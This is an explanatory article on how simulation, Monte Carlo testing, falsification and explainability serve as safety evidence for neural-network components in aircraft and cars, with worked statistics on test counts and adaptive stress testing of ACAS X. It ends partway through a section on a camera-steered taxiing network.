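# Simulation, Monte Carlo testing and explainability as safety evidence for machine-learning systems

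## What do verification and validation require, and why are neural networks a hard case?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, car brakes and hospital ventilators. The makers of such a system have to show that it is safe enough before anyone relies on it. Over several decades, engineers have settled on a routine for this, in which they write down what the system must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test the software against the requirements.

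Verification and validation are hard to apply to machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers want to use it anyway because no hand-written program recognises a pedestrian in a camera image nearly as well. They therefore rely on other evidence, much of it from simulation and from tools that probe a trained system from outside. The value of that evidence depends on what it has to replace.

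### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that a system that meets those requirements also does what its users need in the real environment. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) summarizes the difference as two questions: did the engineers build the system correctly, and did they build the right system?

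Sample code in *SWE-219*, a page of NASA's software handbook, applies an emergency brake if a sensor reading exceeds a threshold and an override switch is off. Suppose the sensor measures how fast a car is closing on whatever lies ahead, and the written requirement matches the code exactly. Testers try the combinations of sensor reading and switch position, the brake works as required, and the function passes verification. Then ice covers the sensor, which reports zero. Because zero is below the threshold, the brake stays off, as specified, and the car hits the van in front. The code has no errors, but nobody who wrote the specification had considered a blocked sensor.

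Validation is harder than verification because nobody has a list of what the specification left out. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies the term "validation" to the requirements themselves. Under its guidance on airliner systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), developers validate that the requirements are complete and correct, then verify that the design meets them. The iced-up sensor is a failure of validation on either usage.

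### The conventional chain

Safety engineering begins with hazards. Engineers list the ways a system could do harm and judge how bad each would be and how often it might happen. Nothing is perfectly safe, so they aim to push the risk below a level that society tolerates. Civil aviation has put numbers on that level. The FAA sorts failure conditions by severity and ties each class to a maximum average probability per flight hour:

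| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less (no calculation required) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
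| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, comes from dividing a limit for the whole aircraft among its possible failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours from all systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, an equal share of that limit is one in a billion hours for each condition.

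The FAA does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be, and it generally does not accept a calculation alone as evidence that a catastrophic failure meets the probability target. Manufacturers also cannot gather enough statistical evidence by flying the aircraft, because this would take far more hours than any test programme could provide.

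Software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code, rather than through wear as a pump does. Exhaustive testing can find these mistakes in a simple system, but the FAA concedes that for a complex one it may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Manufacturers then use development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors at every stage, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. For aircraft software, they usually follow an industry guideline called DO-178C. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), developers should satisfy every objective that DO-178C sets for the software's assigned level.

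Two of its demands matter here, and the first is traceability. According to Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, every high-level requirement must trace to the code that implements it, and every piece of code must trace back to a requirement that explains why it is there. Test cases must also trace to requirements.

The other is structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. The Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives the steps. Level C software needs tests that execute every statement, and Level B adds tests in which every decision goes each possible way. Level A, the most critical, adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, for which testers must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the emergency brake, three tests are enough:

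- High reading, override off: the brake comes on.
- Low reading, override off: the brake stays off, so the reading matters by itself.
- High reading, override on: the brake stays off, so the override matters by itself.

Coverage measures how thoroughly tests exercise the existing code, so it can't detect missing code. Tests can achieve 100 percent modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) even if the software doesn't account for ice. Coverage is most useful when combined with traceability to requirements. If a full set of requirements-based tests never reaches a line, that line is either dead code or does something no requirement calls for.

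Verification and validation require a requirement precise enough to test, which Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, calls an actionable specification. If the specification states the starting conditions and the conditions that must hold at the end, a program is correct when it always finishes with the end conditions met, provided the starting conditions were met. An engineer can also deduce from such a specification what would count as wrong behaviour.

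### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long formula whose constants come from data. Its basic unit, the node or artificial neuron, takes in some numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant called the bias:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The node then passes the sum through a simple activation function, often one that returns the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard arrangement, in which nodes sit in layers and each layer feeds the next. A network is deep if it has several hidden layers between input and output. For a camera image, the inputs are pixel values, and the outputs might be scores for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road".

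A large network has millions or billions of weights. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and so are the scores. In supervised learning, engineers assemble training data, for instance a million images labelled by hand, and choose a loss function, which gives a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on those data. An algorithm works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly accordingly, and repeats this many thousands of times. Reinforcement learning, which is common for controllers, uses no labels. The network acts, often in a simulator, and training adjusts the weights so that its actions lead to a higher numerical reward.

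The training loss rarely reaches zero. Even if it does, the National Academies committee points out, nothing guarantees a correct answer on the next new image; theorists have proved bounds on the error, but under assumptions that practice violates. Developers therefore keep back a separate set of labelled examples, the test data, and measure accuracy there. Guidance such as the University of York's *Verification of the learned model* makes that separation a condition of any test. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of "validation data", by which they mean examples for tuning a model during development. It has nothing to do with validation in the safety engineer's sense.)

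### Where the chain breaks

It is hard to write a requirement that defines "pedestrian". The word certainly covers a person on foot, but it is less clear whether it covers someone on crutches, in a wheelchair, pushing a bicycle or lying in the road, or a life-size picture of a person on the side of a bus. Every clause added to the definition brings new borderline cases, and no such definition translates into pixel values, which are all that the network receives. Goodloe makes the same point with birds, noting that a developer may have many gigabytes of pictures and still have nothing that would count as a specification of a hummingbird.

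In practice, the training examples are the specification. The National Academies committee accepts this and concludes that the specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect every possible combination of camera image and laser scanner reading. Safety then depends on the assumption that, for an input between two training examples, both the right answer and the network's answer lie between the examples' labels. This assumption is called smoothness.

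The difficulty of verifying neural networks comes from the task as much as from the technology. Goodloe's example of an easier case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that issues manoeuvre guidance as well as alerts. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can write precise requirements for it and check a neural network against them. Perception has no conventional method from which to derive such requirements, and it is where engineers most want to use neural networks.

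Even if someone wrote an adequate requirement for pedestrians, engineers could not trace it into the code, since the behaviour is in the weights, and no particular weight exists because of the clause about wheelchairs. Nearly everything that matters in a neural network is data, and software engineers have already seen what can happen when data is neglected. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that disrupted 8.5 million Windows systems, some of them critical to hospitals, banks and airlines. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) paraphrases the company's initial analysis: it had validated its last code release in February, and had released only data the night before.

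Structural coverage also reveals little about whether a neural network works correctly. The code that runs a plain network is a few short loops that multiply, add and compare with zero, so a single photograph executes practically every line. The same photograph produces both positive and negative sums, which exercise both outcomes of the comparison. Because the comparison contains only one condition, even MC/DC is complete. Replacing the trained weights with random ones makes the network's answers useless but does not change the coverage report. Researchers have proposed counting activated neurons instead of lines, but Goodloe judges such coverage easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

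Testing also requires a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is right. For the brake, the requirement is the oracle, because anyone can use it to work out the expected output for any pair of inputs. For a street scene, the oracle is usually a person who has drawn a box around each pedestrian. Drawing boxes is slow, and people leave some out or put them in the wrong place. This works for existing labelled images, but there may be no oracle for the countless images a tester might generate, or for a question like "was that lane change reasonable?" Simulation helps somewhat, because the simulator records where it placed each pedestrian and whether the car struck one.

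### What a test result depends on

Without requirements-based testing, the main argument left is that the network will do well in use because it did well on a sample. This statistical argument requires the sample to resemble the conditions of use.

Engineers describe a system's intended use in two ways that are easy to confuse. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as motorways in daylight and good weather. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations the system will encounter. Two taxi fleets can have the same design domain but very different profiles if only one of them works mostly near schools in the afternoon.

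The difference matters because training favours common cases. Suppose a network errs on 1 percent of ordinary scenes and 20 percent of unusual ones. If unusual scenes make up 1 percent of the traffic, its overall error rate is about 1.2 percent. In a place where they make up 20 percent, the rate is 4.8 percent, about four times as high, even though the network has not changed. This is one form of distribution shift, a mismatch between a network's training data and the data it receives after deployment. The National Academies committee says this often occurs in medical imaging, when a system trained on a university hospital's patients is used at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural people. Shift also arises when the training data did not cover some part of the design domain or came from a simulator that differs from the real world.

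One remedy is to have the system detect when its inputs differ from those it was trained on. But the detector is usually learned too, with errors of its own, and it tends to represent only the features its training task needed. Testing it requires a representative sample of novel inputs, and the committee concludes that no one can check before deployment whether the known novelties resemble future ones.

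Testing is also harder because a vehicle's outputs change its later inputs. An image classifier can be tested on stored pictures because its answer to one picture has no effect on the next. If a car steers slightly left, the next camera frame shows a different view, and a small error may fade over the following seconds or grow until the car leaves its lane. A recording of a past drive shows only what followed from the actions taken on that drive. Closed-loop simulation instead feeds the system's outputs into a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, computes what happens next, and generates new sensor readings from the result, many times a second.

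### The gap, and what engineers put in it

The National Academies committee compares the accuracy of machine learning with the standard for safety-critical systems. A strong image classifier scores 97.0 percent on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, according to a 2019 paper. A common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or 99.9999999 percent correct. The committee holds that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close that gap.

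The two figures can't be compared directly, because the 3 percent error rate is per photograph and aviation's 10⁻⁹ is failures per flight hour. A car camera that takes 30 frames a second takes 108,000 an hour, so at 3 percent it would get more than 3,000 of them wrong. Missing a pedestrian in one frame delays detection by only a thirtieth of a second if the system finds them in the next, but missing them for two seconds in a row could be fatal. How component errors turn into accidents therefore depends on how they cluster and how the rest of the system handles them. This is the basis for the committee's advice to design the whole system to meet the target even though its learned parts cannot, for instance by adding radar and laser sensors that still work when the camera fails.

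More fundamentally, the committee finds that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers differ in methods, standards and culture, and have had little to do with each other. Machine-learning researchers have concentrated on the average performance of single components on benchmarks, which gives little weight to rare events. Safety engineers care about rare events above all, and their standards call for components that people can interpret and trace.

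Engineers who have to field a neural network work with four kinds of evidence, each meant to support a different claim. Monte Carlo testing runs many simulated tests drawn at random from an operational profile and counts the failures, to support a claim that the failure rate under that profile is below some figure. Falsification deliberately searches for any input or sequence of events that makes the system violate a requirement. Finding one proves that the failure can happen in the simulator. If a long search finds none, engineers would like to claim that such failures are rare. Input-output mapping describes how the outputs change across whole ranges of inputs, to support a claim about a region, such as that no closing speed between two values ever leads to a missed brake. For some networks and some properties, mathematicians can try to prove such a claim.

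Explanation tools try to show why a network produced a particular output. Many of them score how much each input contributed. The hope is to show, for example, that the network responded to a pedestrian and not to the painted crossing under her feet. Specialists disagree about the value of these tools as safety evidence. The National Academies committee wants engineers to have them during validation, and cites a classifier that told bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. Goodloe agrees that explanations help developers debug a network and investigators reconstruct an accident, but he finds it unclear how they help assure that a system is safe.

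## How many random tests would show that a system is safe enough?

Monte Carlo testing, which draws test cases at random from the operational profile, is the most direct way to find out how often a system fails. Halving the failure rate that engineers want to demonstrate doubles the number of tests they need, and a system that must almost never fail needs more tests than any test programme could run.

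### Counting failures

Suppose every test has the same unknown probability p of ending in failure. If engineers run N independent tests and see k failures, their estimate of p is k/N. Ten failures in 10,000 simulated drives give an estimate of 1 in 1,000. Another 10,000 drives would probably give a slightly different count. The typical size of that variation, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) for small p.

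Np is the number of failures engineers should expect to see, so the accuracy depends on how many failures turn up and hardly at all on how many tests pass. With 10 expected failures, the relative error is about 32 percent. Getting it down to 10 percent takes 100 failures, which means 100,000 tests if p is 1 in 1,000 and 100 billion if p is 1 in a billion. (Importance sampling, which makes dangerous cases more common and then corrects for having done so, can reduce these numbers.)

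### Passing every test

The maker of a safety-critical system hopes to see no failures in testing. The estimated failure rate, k/N, is then zero, which is not credible. It is more useful to ask how high the true failure rate could plausibly be, given that the system passed every test.

A system with failure probability p passes N independent tests with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Engineers choose N so that this probability is no more than 1 − C, where C is the confidence level they want. Solving for N gives the zero-failure bound:

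N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95 percent confidence, the numerator is ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, the denominator is about −p, so N is about 3/p. The table applies this to one-minute tests run in real time.

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Time on one simulator | Time on 1,000 simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours | 3 minutes |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 5.7 years | 2 days |
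| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 5,700 years | 5.7 years |

The 95 percent confidence level means that a system right at the limit would pass by luck only one time in 20. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95 percent chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what engineers knew about the system before testing.

Good systems can also fail the test. A system with half the allowed failure rate will average 1.5 failures in 3/p tests, so it has only a 22 percent chance of finishing with none. Even a system with a tenth of the allowed rate has about a one in four chance of at least one failure. Engineers can design the test to permit one failure, but they then need about 4.7/p tests.

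### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 worked out what this means for software that lives depend on. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a control program that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission. It processes 10 inputs a second, or 360,000 per mission. If each input has the same probability p of causing a failure, and K inputs arrive per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

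1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ Ktp

when the result is small. The program can therefore afford a failure probability of only about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. At that rate, testers would wait 10¹⁰ hours on average to see a single failure, which is more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still wait 114 years.

Butler and Finelli then looked for ways around the problem. One was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For six programs from an earlier experiment, the fitted trend implied that the last bug that had to be fixed for the program to meet its target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

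Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But engineers can confirm independence only by measuring how often versions fail together, and joint failures are as rare as the system failures they were trying to measure. In one experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence predicted. The same objection applies to a car that relies on radar when its camera fails. Multiplying the two failure rates is right only if no common cause, such as heavy snow, makes both sensors fail at once.

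Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They thought a requirement of 10⁻⁹ was not absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But they argued that nobody could show that a given program met it. A good track record helps less than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and engineers knew nothing about it before that, the chance that it succeeds next time is 11/12. Proofs apply to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining these kinds of evidence with testing raises confidence, but not nearly enough.

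These arguments rule out using tests to demonstrate ultra-high reliability in programs that run continuously, but not more modest claims. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program receiving one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

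### Miles on the road

Cars have an easier target than airliners, because human drivers kill people far more often than aircraft systems do. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, treats each mile as a test and applies the zero-failure bound. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than the 2013 rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of the report, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

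That is the best case, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, and even a somewhat safer one would probably have at least one. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet with some deaths would have to drive. Estimating a fatality rate near the human one to within 20 percent takes 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths. If the fleet is 20 percent safer than human drivers, it would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating that it is safer, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years.

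Testing the injury rate takes far fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles are enough to show that autonomous cars do no worse, and the hundred cars could drive them in two months. Inferring the fatality rate from the injury rate assumes that they produce the same mix of minor and deadly crashes as human drivers, which may not be true because autonomous cars make different mistakes.

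Kalra and Paddock assume that risk is the same on every mile and that the human benchmark is known and constant. The US rate has changed since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. The benchmark also averages over all roads, weather and vehicle types, including motorcycles, because the report is about cars that can drive anywhere a person can. A fleet that works only in sunny suburbs needs to be safer than human drivers in those conditions.

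### What the count takes for granted

Simulation makes it easy to run many tests, but those tests may not be independent. Suppose engineers build 30 traffic scenes and vary each one 100 times by changing the colours of the cars and the height of the sun. If the variations of a scene all tend to pass or fail together, the resulting 3,000 tests are closer to 30 independent ones. If every test passed, the engineers could then rule out only a failure rate of about 1 in 10, whereas 3,000 independent tests could rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

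The scenes must also come from the right operational profile. For example, one trip in 10,000 might involve a fallen tree across the road, which the car always hits. If the simulator never generates fallen trees, the car can pass three million tests, and engineers will claim a failure rate below one in a million when the true rate is at least 100 times higher. Running more tests in the same simulator would not reveal the error. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a product's reliability is always specific to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another.

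Even with the right profile, one overall figure can hide poor performance in some conditions. If rain at night makes up 2 percent of driving, 3,000 random tests include about 60 in those conditions. When all 3,000 pass, engineers can put the overall failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but the rate for rain at night only below 1 in 20. For this reason, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose dividing the operational design domain into situations, estimating the failure probability in each, and weighting the results by how often each situation occurs. Engineers can then see where they have too little data, and can recalculate the total if the mix changes. The method still requires the failure rate to be roughly constant within each situation, and every extra condition multiplies the number of situations that need testing.

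A failure counts only if the test oracle detects it. An oracle that misses half of all failures at random doubles the number of tests required, but more tests cannot make up for an oracle that never detects a particular kind of failure. If the simulator records collisions but not cyclists forced onto the pavement, no number of passed tests is evidence that this doesn't happen. Butler and Finelli add that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it, which reduces the time saved by running a simulator faster than real time.

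Test results also apply only to the version of the system that was tested, so strictly the count of tests goes back to zero after every change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. To be confident that it hasn't, engineers have to run the new version for a long time without a failure. Retraining a neural network is harder to reason about than a small code fix because it can change every weight. A network retrained to recognise wheelchairs may become slightly worse at recognising bicycles.

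Engineers cannot restore the count by rerunning the old tests either. If they used failures in those tests to decide what to fix, the new version is tuned to them, and passing them is weaker evidence than passing fresh tests drawn from the same profile. Running fresh tests in simulation is practical for modest targets, since three million take two days on the thousand simulators in the table. On the road, a company that updates its software every month would never finish driving the 275 million miles with any one version.

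### Starting from prior evidence

Resetting to zero seems too harsh, because engineers know something about a system before they test it. They may have tested an earlier version, or know how similar systems have performed. They can use this knowledge with Bayesian statistics, by describing their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updating it as test results come in.

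Littlewood and Strigini give the formula for a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another t hours is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

where a and b describe the prior. With a = 1, b works like a number of failure-free hours that engineers credit to the system before testing starts. If they credit it with none, the probability is t₀/(t₀ + t), so a system that has run for 1,000 hours has a 50:50 chance of running for another 1,000. To claim an even chance of a million hours after the same test, they must have credited it with 999,000 hours in advance. The test has contributed almost nothing. Littlewood and Strigini accept strong priors only if they have a scientific foundation, and they doubted that most claims for software development methods had one.

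Choosing the prior distribution is also a problem. Two assessors with the same knowledge may choose different priors, and the answer for very rare failures depends on the part of the distribution they know least about. Strigini, Zhao, Littlewood and others have developed conservative Bayesian inference to address this. The assessor commits to only one or two statements about the failure rate, and the analyst uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic result while still agreeing with those statements. Whatever the true shape of the assessor's beliefs, the real answer is at least that good.

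Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a program has no faults, but makes no assumption about its failure rate if it does have them. The worst-case prior puts the remaining 10 percent on a failure rate low enough to give the program about an even chance of passing the test, but high enough that it could fail soon afterwards. Even with this prior, after t₀ hours without failure the program has at least a 97 percent chance of surviving another t₀ hours, compared with 50 percent for the assessor who started with no information about the program.

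Nobody could honestly say this about a perception network, which certainly gets some images wrong. A more believable statement is that the whole system's failure probability is at most ε, where ε is some way below the required limit L. If the assessor holds this with probability θ, the worst prior puts all the good systems at ε and all the bad ones just above L. After N passes, the assessor's confidence that the system is within the limit is at least

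θ(1 − ε)ᴺ / [θ(1 − ε)ᴺ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ᴺ]

Take a limit of one in a million and set ε at a tenth of that. The number of failure-free tests needed for 95 percent confidence then depends heavily on θ:

| Initial belief that the system is ten times better than required | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 830,000 |
| 50 percent | 3.3 million |
| 10 percent | 5.7 million |

The zero-failure bound requires 3 million tests. The optimist needs a little under a third of that number, and the sceptic needs nearly twice it. For a limit of one in a billion, the optimist still needs 830 million tests.

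The distance between ε and L also matters. If the assessor will say only that the system probably meets the limit, so that ε equals L, passing tests does not raise the guaranteed confidence. The worst-case prior then puts the good systems exactly at the limit and the bad ones just above it, and no realistic amount of testing can tell them apart. The method helps when engineers have evidence that the system is well within the limit.

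In the same way, evidence for the safety of a network could give some initial confidence in a retrained version. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and without one, how much confidence to carry over is a matter of judgement.

### From missed frames to missed signs

All these calculations use failures of the whole system, but machine-learning engineers usually measure errors per image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works out how to convert one measure into the other. Aviation guidelines deliberately avoid assigning failure probabilities to conventional software, but Pai expects regulators to require them for learned components.

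His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and a neural network looks for the sign in each one. A simple rule confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign no more than twice in 10,000 taxi operations.

If the network misses the sign in each image with probability q, and the misses are independent, the system fails when at least 7 of the 12 images are misses. The binomial distribution gives the probability:

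P(system misses the sign) = Σ C(12, i) qⁱ (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Pai finds that q can be as high as about 0.124 before the system breaks its limit, and sets the requirement at 0.1. With q = 0.1, the formula gives about 1 missed sign in 20,000. A network that is wrong in one image out of ten has become part of a system that is wrong far less often, because seven misses out of twelve would be a remarkable run of bad luck.

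But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so the misses are not independent. Suppose that low sun shines straight into the camera on 1 percent of approaches, and that the network misses the sign in 90 percent of frames on those approaches and 9.2 percent on all others. The average over all images is still 10 percent, but the system now misses nearly every sign in the glare, or about 1 sign in 100 overall. That is 200 times the rate for independent misses and 50 times the limit. If all 12 frames always succeeded or failed together, the system would miss 1 sign in 10.

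| How misses occur, at an average of 10 percent per image | Signs the system misses |
|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mostly independently, with glare on 1 percent of approaches | 1 in 100 |
| In all 12 frames or none | 1 in 10 |

A test on a shuffled pile of photographs would give the same score in all three cases.

Pai acknowledges that real frames are correlated. He defends using the independent model to set requirements because random errors lie between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. The glare example weakens this defence, since its network meets the 10 percent requirement and still makes the system unsafe. But Pai requires engineers to verify the system on realistic, correlated sequences rather than with the model, and to check the limits on both missed signs and missed images.

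Measuring the per-image rate saves little testing. By a bound that Pai calls pessimistic, estimating the rate to within 0.012 with 99.9 percent confidence takes at least 26,393 independent images, and 12 frames of the same sign do not count as 12 independent images. Directly testing the limit on missed signs at 95 percent confidence takes about 15,000 separate approaches with no missed signs, in the mix of light and weather that the aircraft will encounter.

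## How can simulation find failures that random tests miss?

Nearly all random tests cover situations that the system handles well. If a car crashes in one simulated drive out of a million, the other 999,999 give engineers nothing to fix. But engineers control the conditions in a simulator, so they can use the result of each run to choose the next one, moving step by step towards the conditions that brought the car closest to a crash. Within a few thousand runs, this kind of search can find a failure that random tests would probably miss. The failures it finds do not by themselves show how often the system fails.

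### Any failure, or the likeliest one

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any violation of a requirement. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable violation under a disturbance model, a probability distribution over variables such as sensor noise, wind and the actions of other drivers. Estimating the failure probability means adding up the probabilities of all the ways the system can fail, and requires its own statistical methods.

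Falsification starts from a requirement that a computer can check, for example that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The program that checks it also computes a score for how close each run came to a violation. The simplest score is the miss distance, the smallest gap between the two vehicles during the run. If a car comes within nine metres of a cyclist in one run and within one metre in another, it passes both tests, but runs similar to the second are a much better place to look for a crash.

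An optimisation algorithm then varies the disturbances and keeps the changes that shrink the gap. It can get stuck at a near miss that no small change turns into a crash, so some algorithms occasionally accept a change that widens the gap to escape. Others build a tree of situations that the simulator can reach and extend it towards the failure. Longer runs are harder for every method to search because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run.

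Falsification often returns failures that nobody can do anything about. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming driver who swerves into the car's lane at the last moment. No car could avoid that crash, and a search that is free to choose the other driver's behaviour will find it every time. Engineers learn more from a crash that ordinary behaviour can cause, which is why the search takes probabilities into account.

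### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Lee and colleagues set it up as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the action. Usually the agent would be the car. Here the car is part of the simulated world, and the agent controls everything that might go wrong around it:

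- The state is the situation in the simulator, including the positions and speeds of all vehicles.
- The action is the disturbance for the next time step, such as an error of 40 centimetres in the measured position of a pedestrian.
- The reward at each ordinary step is log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance x in state s.
- At the end of the run, the agent receives a fixed bonus if the system failed. If it did not, the agent loses an amount equal to the miss distance.

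The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Using logarithms as rewards turns that product into a sum, so the total reward reflects how probable the whole sequence is. Suppose one crash needs three sensor errors, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and another needs a single error with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The rewards come to about −6.9 and −11.5, so the first crash gives the agent the higher reward. If the bonus is large enough, the agent looks for a failure first and then for more probable ways to cause it.

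Lee and colleagues solve the problem with Monte Carlo tree search. Each node of the tree is a moment in the run, and each branch is a disturbance that the algorithm has tried at that moment. Starting from the root, the algorithm repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average total reward after taking that branch, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the algorithm has taken the branch, and c sets how much it explores. The second term favours branches that it has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree, the algorithm adds a new branch, finishes the run with random disturbances, and uses the total reward to update Q along the whole path. After thousands of repetitions, most runs go through the most promising parts of the tree.

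Alternatively, deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose a disturbance for any state. The network can apply what it has learned to states it has not seen, but the method often needs more simulation runs and its training is less stable.

Tree search has to return to earlier points in a run, which is difficult if the internal state of the system under test is hidden. Lee and colleagues solve this by choosing the seeds of the simulator's random number generator instead of the disturbances themselves. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the algorithm can return to any point by replaying them, and engineers can replay a failure exactly.

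### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which the FAA was developing to replace TCAS, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The prototypes came as compiled programs. In the simulator, the agent controlled how the pilots turned and climbed when they weren't following an instruction. The pilots obeyed instructions after a five-second delay, and the sensors had no noise. A failure was a near mid-air collision, meaning that aircraft came within the 500 and 100 feet given above.

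The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Random simulation with the same computing time as the two-aircraft search found none. The 18 percent is not an estimate of risk, because the encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near collision and the search then picked the worst behaviour it could find.

Most of the failures required unusual flying, such as a pilot suddenly climbing hard towards an aircraft about to pass overhead. The designers could guard against this by making ACAS X warn earlier, but that would cause more unnecessary alerts. A failure involving three aircraft was more useful. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received contradictory messages and then the same instruction, so they kept closing without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already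 knew of this weakness, and the teams behind ACAS X and TCAS were both working on it.

A differential version of the method looks for cases where one system fails and another does not. It runs two simulators on the same seeds and rewards the agent for a near collision in one and a wide miss in the other. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best sequences for each. They found 28 near collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 that happened with TCAS but not with ACAS X. Some of the 28 arose because ACAS X alerts later, which avoids needless warnings but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

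The comparison of 39 with 28 is weaker than it looks, since sequences from the same starting position may be close variants of each other. The 28 came from 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22. Even the counts of starting positions reflect how easily the search found failures, which may differ from how often failures would occur. Better evidence that ACAS X is safer overall comes from ordinary simulation of 75 million encounters, in which the probability of a near collision fell from 4.4 to 3.6 in 10,000. The differential search is better at showing where the new system is worse. According to the 2020 journal version of *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in 2018.

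### A network that steers by camera

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applies the method to a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft. In a flight simulator, a camera on the wing of a small Cessna took one picture a second. Each picture was reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels, which the network turned into a rudder command. The network did well in 400 random runs. The aircraft started up to 5 metres off the centreline, and 20 seconds later it was never much more than a metre away.

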